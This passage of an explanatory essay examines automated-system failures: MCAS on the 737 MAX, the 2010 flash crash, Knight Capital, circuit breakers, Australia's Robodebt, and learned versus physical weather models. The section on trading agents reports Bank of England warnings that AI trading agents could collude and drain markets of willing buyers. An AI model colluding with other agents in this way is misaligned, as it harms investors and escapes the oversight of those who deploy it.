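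MCAS could not recognise when it was operating outside the conditions it was designed for, although the second sensor on the Lion Air plane gave normal readings throughout. Comparing the two sensors would have caught the fault on both accident flights. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, and a fleet makes a million flights a year. A system with one sensor would activate wrongly on about ten flights a year. If two sensors failed independently, both would be wrong on the same flight only once in 10,000 years. The true benefit is smaller because real sensors can fail together, for example through icing or a shared maintenance error.

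The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. The new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can't determine from two readings which sensor is right, but it doesn't need to, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. By contrast, turning off TCAS commands near the ground is safe only if somebody else is keeping the aircraft apart.

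The redesign also limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack rises too high. MCAS can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. Before they fly the MAX, pilots have to practise handling the failure and its accompanying alarms in a simulator.

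## Trading algorithms: the crash of 6 May 2010 and Knight Capital

Two TCAS units can coordinate because all manufacturers follow the same published rules, but trading firms write their programs separately and keep them secret. Each program may do what its owner intended, but prices depend on how all the programs react to one another, and no firm can test that in advance. On 6 May 2010, such reactions helped push American share prices down sharply and back up within about half an hour. Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when its own faulty software sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes.

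### An order to sell 75,000 contracts

The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The SEC regulates share trading in the United States, and the CFTC regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. On 6 May, investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, so a fund that owns shares can sell E-Minis to protect itself against a fall. The regulators did not name the company, but news organisations widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's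 *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume was reasonable, since a large order usually disturbs a busy market less than a quiet one. The program used volume as a proxy for the number of buyers willing to buy and hold the contracts. It could not distinguish those buyers from traders who were passing the same contracts back and forth.

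The same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. Its staff placed some of those orders by hand and used programs that took price and time into account as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The earlier sale shows that the company had a slower and more flexible method available, though one sale on a different day is not a controlled comparison.

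### How the program sped itself up

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try never to hold much for long. They bought many of the first contracts the fund company sold. A few minutes later they began selling them, and because few other investors wanted to buy, they sold largely to one another. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. These trades increased the trading volume, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster.

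An invented example shows how quickly this can build up. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands 12 times before someone keeps it. Buyers who keep their contracts will take 1,000 of the program's contracts a minute at the current price, and every further 1,000 lowers the price by 0.5%.

| Minute | Program sells | Total volume | Price fall so far |
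|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 20,800 | 0% |
| 2 | 1,870 | 32,500 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2,920 | 45,100 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 4,060 | 58,700 | 2.9% |

In the first minute the program sells 9% of the usual 10,000 contracts, or 900. Those 900 contracts produce 10,800 trades, which roughly doubles the volume, so in the second minute the program sells about twice as many. If each contract changed hands only three times, the volume would level off at about 13,700 a minute, and the price would be down only 0.3% after four minutes.

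If each contract the program sells leads to m trades, those trades make it sell another 0.09 × m contracts a minute later. If that product is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the selling settles down, but if it is above 1, the selling keeps growing. The threshold is about 11 trades per contract. The program's instructions are the same above and below this threshold, and someone who tested it in a calm market would see no sign of the problem. An instruction to stop after a 1% fall would have halted the program during the third minute.

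### Five seconds without trading

On 6 May, the E-Mini fell fastest between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m., losing more than 5%. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders bought and sold about 27,000 contracts, almost half the volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange where the E-Mini trades paused the market for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, an article based on the exchange's trading records, explains that traders can submit, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but the exchange completes no trades. The exchange then reopens the market with an auction, as it does every morning. Buyers came back during the pause, and prices soon began to rise. Slides that SEC and CFTC staff (2010) prepared that month also date the start of the rebound to the pause. Stopping trades for five seconds broke the loop and gave buy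 orders time to accumulate, but the timing does not prove that the pause caused the recovery.

Many shares kept falling after the futures had turned. Firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved strangely. This was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, few real buyers remained. Some of the remaining offers to buy were placeholders at a penny a share, which nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9%, or nearly 1,000 points, and it regained much of this before the close.

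### Who or what caused the crash

CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, objected to the regulators' focus on the fund company's order. The order made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Mini contracts traded that day, and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The fund company also sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again. Waddell & Reed similarly argued that markets normally absorb trades of that size easily, as quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

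The program's small share of the volume does not show that it was harmless, because trades between high-frequency traders inflate the total. In the invented example, the program causes the whole price fall but never makes up more than 7% of the volume. Its share also drops whenever volume rises quickly, since it aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. CME's point about the rebound is stronger, because the program kept selling under the same rule after the pause and prices still rose. The program therefore could not have caused the crash without a shortage of buyers. CME also had an interest in showing that its own market had worked properly.

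Economists who studied the trading records found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the previous three days. The traders bought and sold aggressively when prices were about to move, and kept their holdings close to a target. The economists concluded that this made the fall worse, but found no change in behaviour that would explain why it began. The same rules had done no comparable damage earlier in the week, when the market had more buyers and no seller of this kind.

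Five years later, American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of manipulating the E-Mini market on the day of the crash. He had used spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept, to give a false impression of supply. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. Programs that use waiting orders to estimate how many people want to sell cannot distinguish genuine orders from fake ones. But according to the authorities, his main program stopped at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. News Anyway's *When Algorithms Collide* (2026) notes that investigators never established whether his orders caused the crash or only made it worse.

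These explanations are largely compatible. European news and false orders could have weakened the market before the sell program and the fast traders drove it down. Nobody can test whether the crash would still have happened if one of these factors had been absent. The regulators' firmest conclusion, quoted by the SEC Historical Society, was that an automated sale of this size can set off extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores prices. The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports blaming a single firm.

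### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones for different exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a series of small oversights made the router buy and sell without limit.

SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In 2012 they wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, and they reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. They intended to delete the old function at the same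 time. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

The scheme began on 1 August 2012. Seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's software had recorded those orders as complete, but the router did not receive that information, much as MCAS did not use the working sensor on the other side of the aircraft. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order.

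Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails to a group of employees, starting at about 8:01, that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Anyone who understood the first e-mail would have had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server before trading began.

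After the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or issue automatic alerts, could not stop orders, and lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If those positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

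Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. Since the trouble had begun on the first day of the new code, they removed that code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses. The SEC's final figure for the loss is more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The $440 million that people still quote was Knight's first estimate.

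In the 2010 crash, the worst of the fall was over in less than five minutes, before people could work out what was happening. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, which was long enough to disconnect the router but not to diagnose the fault safely while the router kept trading. They had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. People can stop a faulty system much sooner if they don't have to understand the fault first.

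### Limits, price bands and circuit breakers

Regulators and exchanges responded to these failures mainly by adding simple rules. A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the market if it is too large, duplicates earlier orders or would take the firm past a set amount of money. The SEC had adopted a rule requiring such limits in November 2010, and it already applied to Knight at the time of its failure. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm met the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

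Knight had missed an earlier chance to find the gap. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost almost $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not check whether others could also send mistaken orders. Adding a cholera rule to MYCIN would have been a similarly narrow fix. A limit on the total value of orders leaving the firm would have worked even if nobody had predicted the particular mistake. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

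A circuit breaker stops trading across a whole market after a large fall. The American one was not triggered in 2010 because the main indexes fell by less than 10%, its first threshold. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m. New York time, according to an exchange filing published by the CFTC. Under the rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

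Price bands similarly prevent individual shares from trading too far from their average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is usually 5% for large companies during most of the day. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. Such a band would have prevented trades at a penny.

These rules also interact. On 24 August 2015 the E-Mini fell to its 5% limit before the stock market opened, and trading paused from 9:25 to 9:30, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. After the opening, the bands led to almost 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds. Traders then had trouble valuing funds that held paused shares, so they were less willing to buy those funds. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for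 the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on two of the breaker's first four days. Critics argued that investors hurried to sell before the next halt, and the authorities suspended the breaker within the week.

### South Korea in 2026

South Korea's exchange has tested circuit breakers unusually often. It halts trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, has been down at least 8% for a minute. A milder measure, called a sidecar, pauses orders from trading programs for five minutes while other investors keep trading. On the country's smaller Kosdaq market, the exchange pauses program buying when futures have been up 6% and the index up 3% for one minute (Kim, 2026, *Buy-side circuit breaker activated on Kosdaq after sharp surge on Thursday*).

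On 7 July 2026 the exchange paused program selling for five minutes at 10:23 a.m., but the KOSPI kept falling and reached the 8% threshold for a full trading halt at 1:51 p.m. The halt was the sixth of the year and only the twelfth in the exchange's history, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). Either the pause was too short or programs were not the main reason for the fall.

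The ninth halt of the year came on 15 October, when investors sold semiconductor shares because of doubts about the AI boom and high American inflation, according to Yonhap's *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026). The index still closed down 7.57%. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) adds that traders could cancel orders during the halt but not place new ones, and that an auction followed before normal trading resumed.

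The Korean halts worked in that they started when the rules required and trading later resumed in an orderly way. They did not bring prices back, whereas the five-second pause in Chicago seemed to. In 2010, prices had fallen far below what investors were willing to pay once they had time to respond. In October 2026, many investors had reasons to think Korean shares were worth less, and a 20-minute break did not change those reasons. A circuit breaker uses the size of a fall as a proxy for disorder, so it halts trading in both situations. Nobody knows how far the KOSPI would have fallen without the halt.

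The American circuit breaker has been triggered less often. On 5 November 2026, a fall in AI shares left the S&P 500 down 4.4% at the close, its worst day since April 2025 but well short of the 7% fall that triggers the breaker, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*.

### Trading agents built on general models

More general programs would not necessarily prevent another loop. An AI agent might detect that prices were collapsing and stop selling, which the fund company's program could not do. But if thousands of agents use the same few models, they may all sell at the same moment. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned of this risk in June 2026 (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). Her colleague Jonathan Hall added in November that such agents could collude and threaten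 the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

In April the Bank's financial policy committee concluded that the financial system was not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, though it expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a commentary by a hydrologist with no trading experience, argues that the committee was looking in the wrong place, because individuals can now build such agents without a bank.

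Breeden said officials were studying circuit breakers and kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Turning off only the faulty models would require identifying them first, which the pause in Chicago did not require because it stopped everyone's trades.

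## Automated benefit debts: Australia's Robodebt

For about four years, the Australian government used a faulty rule to calculate welfare debts in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme compared tax records with the earnings that benefit recipients had reported, and demanded money when the two did not match. Knight Capital had to stop its faulty router within the hour because the company itself was losing millions of dollars a minute, but the people who lost money to Robodebt had little power to stop it. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

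The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Its overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases these benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so that somebody who loses work gets help while they need it. Tax records show only the total an employer paid a worker over a stated period, which could be the whole tax year even if the job lasted only a few months. The Robodebt program divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period (26 for a full year), a method called income averaging. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported while on benefits, and the person did not explain the difference, the program calculated a debt.

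Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Their tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The program therefore adds A$1,000 of undeclared income to each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit. Suppose the benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earning A$1,000 in a fortnight would then cut the payment by A$450. The table compares three invented people who each earned A$26,000 in the year and reported no earnings to the benefits office.

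| Invented person | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for half the year and claimed only in the other half | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Claimed all year while earning A$1,000 every fortnight | A$11,700 | A$11,700 |
| Claimed all year while earning A$2,000 in half of the fortnights | A$6,500 | A$11,700 |

All three have the same tax record, so no calculation that uses only that record can tell them apart. Averaging gives the right debt for the person with steady earnings. It overcharges the third person by A$5,200, even though that person did hide income. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would raise the first person's debt to A$6,435.

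Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, was in much the same position as the first person. She had worked full time for the first six months of the tax year, then claimed a student payment when she stopped to study. The department averaged her wages over the whole year.

### How common irregular earnings were

Averaging works for people whose pay is the same every fortnight, but very few benefit recipients are paid that way. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients who had any income, below 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the tax year, compared with about 5% on the main unemployment payment and 5% to 10% on parenting payments. Small variations would hardly affect a benefit, but more than 80% of the people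 with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

In the invented comparison of a narrow and a general system, the narrow one was the better choice only until outside cases passed 2%. Under Robodebt, at least 90% of the recipients with earnings were outside cases. Irregular pay was normal for the people this rule covered, unlike a broken leg, which is a rare exception to a good rule. Australian governments had even encouraged irregular pay, with Parliament amending social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, according to ANU Reporter.

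In 2014, before the scheme started, the Department of Human Services, which ran it, compared averaged debts with debts that officers had calculated by hand. The two amounts differed in just over 95% of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage does not show how large the differences were, but the department should have investigated them.

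### What officers had done before

The department had compared benefit and tax records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year, officers picked about 20,000 files with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. They seldom used averaging, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed that their pay had been regular.

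Robodebt kept the comparison with tax data but removed most of the inquiry. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of people officers had previously reviewed in a year. Recipients had to disprove the tax figure themselves, for work done up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and others would not help. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

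As a fallback, the program referred each mismatch to the recipient before it calculated a debt. If recipients did not reply, the department averaged their annual income, even though they might have moved house and never seen the letter. About 60% of the people in a 2015 pilot did not respond. Many who did reply confirmed their employer and earnings, as the letter asked, because the annual total was correct. The program then averaged that total and raised a debt, though they had not been warned that it would.

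By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had processed. It reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. The true error rate was probably much higher, because the 80% included debts that averaging had created.

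### The warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law and policy, had advised against averaging before the scheme began. Officials received further warnings almost every year until it ended:

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. | Human Services kept developing the plan. |
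| February 2015 | A brief told ministers that the law would have to change. | The later proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. |
| Mid-2015 | Most people in the pilot did not respond. | Human Services went ahead without a proper evaluation. |
| 2016 to 2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. | Human Services corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. |
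| August 2018 | A law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. | Social Services never had the advice finalised. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. | The government stopped relying on averaging alone. |

The best chance to stop Robodebt early came in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined it. Social Services gave his office a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort", but withheld the 2014 advice. When the office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process. The Ombudsman reported that the program's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next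 two years.

Staff who dealt with recipients noticed the errors too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, another employee reported that officers could not check the program's results against evidence that the recipient or employer had already supplied. In some cases, then, the department already had information that would have shown a debt was wrong.

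### Harm, refunds and settlements

Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The department deducted repayments from current benefits and could take former recipients' tax refunds. The Royal Commission found that some people died by suicide after the department raised debts against them, and that neither department reviewed the whole scheme in response.

Amato's case reached the Federal Court in 2019. The government settled it, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not establish that she owed a debt. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on that basis alone. In May 2020 it promised to refund what people had paid towards debts based on averaged data and to cancel the rest. The Royal Commission put the cancelled debts at A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier report calling for the commission, estimated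 that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people.

Recipients also brought a class action for compensation. The court approved a first settlement of A$112 million in June 2021, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* records. The recipients' lawyers appealed in 2024 because the Royal Commission had since uncovered evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigations. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and expected payments to people who had chosen an individual assessment to start in mid-2028.

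About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The 2015 budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Was the rule or its management at fault?

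If the rule itself was at fault, bringing people back into the process should not have helped much while they still relied on averaging, because they could not correct a debt without knowing when the recipient earned the money. The department twice came close to testing this. In 2015, before the online system was ready, officers handled cases by hand but still used averages when recipients did not respond, and the number of averaged debts rose greatly. In 2017, after public criticism, the minister required a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt. The scheme continued for more than two years and still raised debts that the government later had to cancel.

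The earlier officers did better mainly because they had more information. They asked employers for the dates and amounts, and a simple formula could then have calculated the debt as well as any officer. Robodebt is therefore consistent with Meehl's finding that formulas match experts, since he compared formulas and experts that had the same facts.

The case against the officials is also strong. Averaging had done far less damage when officers used it sparingly and with other evidence. Officials chose to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people, knew of advice that it was unlawful, and in some cases hid that advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services officers during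 the preparation of the 2015 proposal and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. The anti-corruption commission did not refer anyone for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

The rule explains why the debts were wrong, and the officials' conduct explains why the government issued so many of them for so long. Honest officials would have had to drop the plan or ask Parliament to change the law. A new law might have made the debts legal, but they would still have been based on income that people had not received.

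Robodebt's original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them, so the promised savings depended on leaving the officers out. The Royal Commission thought that earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money from those years, because they had targeted the largest mismatches. To get accurate debts, the department could have kept the automatic comparison as a way to choose files, but it would have recovered less.

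### Would individual judgement be better?

Governments use fixed rules for benefits because two people in the same situation should get the same amount. A rule also lets a claimant check the reasons for a decision and gives an appeal body a clear standard to check it against. An official with wide discretion may respond better to unusual circumstances but may also favour people who are articulate or likeable.

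Robodebt offered few of these advantages. It treated people with the same tax record alike, even though some had been out of work when they claimed and others had not. Its debt notices did not explain the calculation. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so recipients could not find out that someone else had already won with the same argument. But the law that the scheme broke was also a rule, and a better one than the cheaper proxy the department replaced it with, because the law used people's actual earnings each fortnight.

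The scheme's uniformity eventually made its errors easier to correct. The argument that defeated Amato's debt applied to every other debt based on averaging alone, so the government could identify those debts and refund people together. If thousands of officials had each made their own mistakes, lawyers would have had to challenge the decisions one by one.

A large language model that assessed each case individually could process the whole file, and might detect that Amato had started studying halfway through the year. It would still need evidence of what she earned in each fortnight. Estimating her earnings only from what students usually earn would repeat Robodebt's central mistake, even if the estimate were plausible.

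Equal treatment would also be harder to guarantee. A language model might treat two similar claimants differently, as one did with patients in the Oxford study. A benefits office could reduce this by fixing the model's instructions and settings, but small changes in how claimants describe themselves might still affect the result. The model could write reasons for each decision, though even convincing reasons might not be the ones that produced it. A tribunal could reconsider the facts of one case, but officials might learn little from its ruling about which other decisions were wrong.

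The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that the government make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them. If an agency publishes its full benefit formula, claimants can use their own figures to recalculate a decision by hand. They could not do this with a language model's published instructions and test results.

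A benefits office could use a language model to find the pay dates and amounts in payslips and bank statements, and keep the formula to calculate the benefit for each fortnight. Before raising any debt, the office would send the claimant the list of amounts to check against their own records. If a document was missing, an officer would ask the employer for it, as officers did before 2015. Before using the model, the office could test its accuracy on old files for which officers had already confirmed the earnings.

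## Weather forecasting: physical equations against learned models in record events

MYCIN, MCAS and Robodebt all did badly in conditions that their fixed rules did not suit. Weather forecasting offers a test of whether learning from data would prevent such failures, because two kinds of narrow system do the same job. Numerical models use physical equations written in advance, and learned models reproduce patterns in decades of past weather. The learned models are now more accurate on average. In tests on weather beyond the historical record, however, the numerical models have often done better, although studies from October 2026 dispute how far that still holds.

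### How the two kinds of model work

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in each. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and water to calculate how these values change over a short time step, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. The best-known such model belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its high-resolution version, HRES, produces a single forecast. ECMWF also runs the model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of this "ensemble" indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

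Learned models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's AIFS are neural networks trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. They contain no physical equations. Each model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state some hours later. To forecast later days, the computer feeds each prediction back into the model.

Learned models still depend on physical ones. ECMWF makes ERA5 by combining past observations with a numerical model, and most learned models start each forecast from conditions estimated in the same way. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that if physical modelling deteriorated, so would the learned models' data and starting conditions.

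### Gains on ordinary weather

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. For half a century, numerical forecasts gained roughly a day of useful range per decade. Two learned models then outperformed them on most measures. GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's numerical model, on 90% of 1,380 measures, and GenCast, which produces ensembles, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

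ECMWF put AIFS into daily operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physical model. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed the physical model by up to 20% on many measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. An upgrade in May 2026 added forecasts of waves and snow cover, and ECMWF says that AIFS beats the newest version of the physical model on both.

Learned models have made large gains in forecasting tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model whose five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km in 2023 and 2024, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. The difference amounts to about 30 hours of extra warning.

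### A test on broken records

Average scores mostly reflect ordinary weather. Even tests on "extremes" often use fairly common events, such as the hottest 2% of cases. *GraphCast* (2022) reported better results than HRES on those cases five and ten days ahead. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) instead examined values that the training data did not contain.

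A record here is any temperature or wind speed in 2018 or 2020 that went beyond the highest temperature, lowest temperature or strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Only land cells outside Antarctica are included. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not counts of separate events.

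The team compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, FuXi, using root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most forecast ranges, and all three beat it on wind. On the record-breaking cases alone, HRES beat all three for heat, cold and wind at nearly every range. Its lead was largest in short-range forecasts and narrowed beyond five days.

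The learned models also forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and they predicted too few records overall. Two days ahead, their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near each place's previous maximum. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

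A user would get no warning of this failure, because a forecast just below the old record looks like an ordinary forecast of a hot day. Consulting several learned models would help less than expected, since Zhang and colleagues found that the models tend to make errors on the same events.

### Training without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly by controlling the training data. They trained five versions of the FourCastNet model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample that contained a major cyclone (Category 3 to 5) anywhere in the world. For others, they removed major cyclones only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached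 Category 5, the strongest class.

The version trained without major cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms, although its training data included many weaker ones. The study's 2024 preprint reports that all versions forecast global weather about equally well, so a forecasting centre that checked only average accuracy would not have detected this failure.

The versions trained without the major storms of one ocean basin did better. They could still forecast Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in the other basin. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) call this translocation in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, and distinguish it from extrapolation, which would mean predicting a stronger event from weaker ones.

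The researchers' main example is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. An average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a box 100 km across, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted a peak of more than 50 mm. FuXi got the timing right but predicted less than the old maximum. The training data included storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from Dubai's weaker storms. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the event quite accurately.

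A weather event that sets a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. Training on many regions therefore widens the range of conditions the model can handle, though it still does only one task. But someone has to know whether the data includes a comparable event, and such events may be rare everywhere. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than numerical models overall, but did worse on the few storms that abruptly changed direction.

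During the Dubai storm, the wind and the humidity were each high but within their past local range. Together, they carried more moisture north than ever before in that area. Checking each input separately would therefore not have identified the storm as unusual.

### Causes and regularities

An invented example shows why an equation can cope with such a combination when a fitted pattern cannot. The moisture that wind carries is the wind speed multiplied by the water in each kilogram of air. Suppose the past data contain only the first three kinds of day in this table:

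| Wind (metres per second) | Water (grams per kilogram) | Moisture carried | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 150 |

The fitted formula is 5 × wind + 10 × water − 50. It matches all the past days exactly, so no test on those days could show that it is wrong. On the new day it gives 150, which is above the old maximum but a quarter too low. Multiplying wind by water gives the right answer because it describes how moisture moves, even when the combination of wind and water is new.

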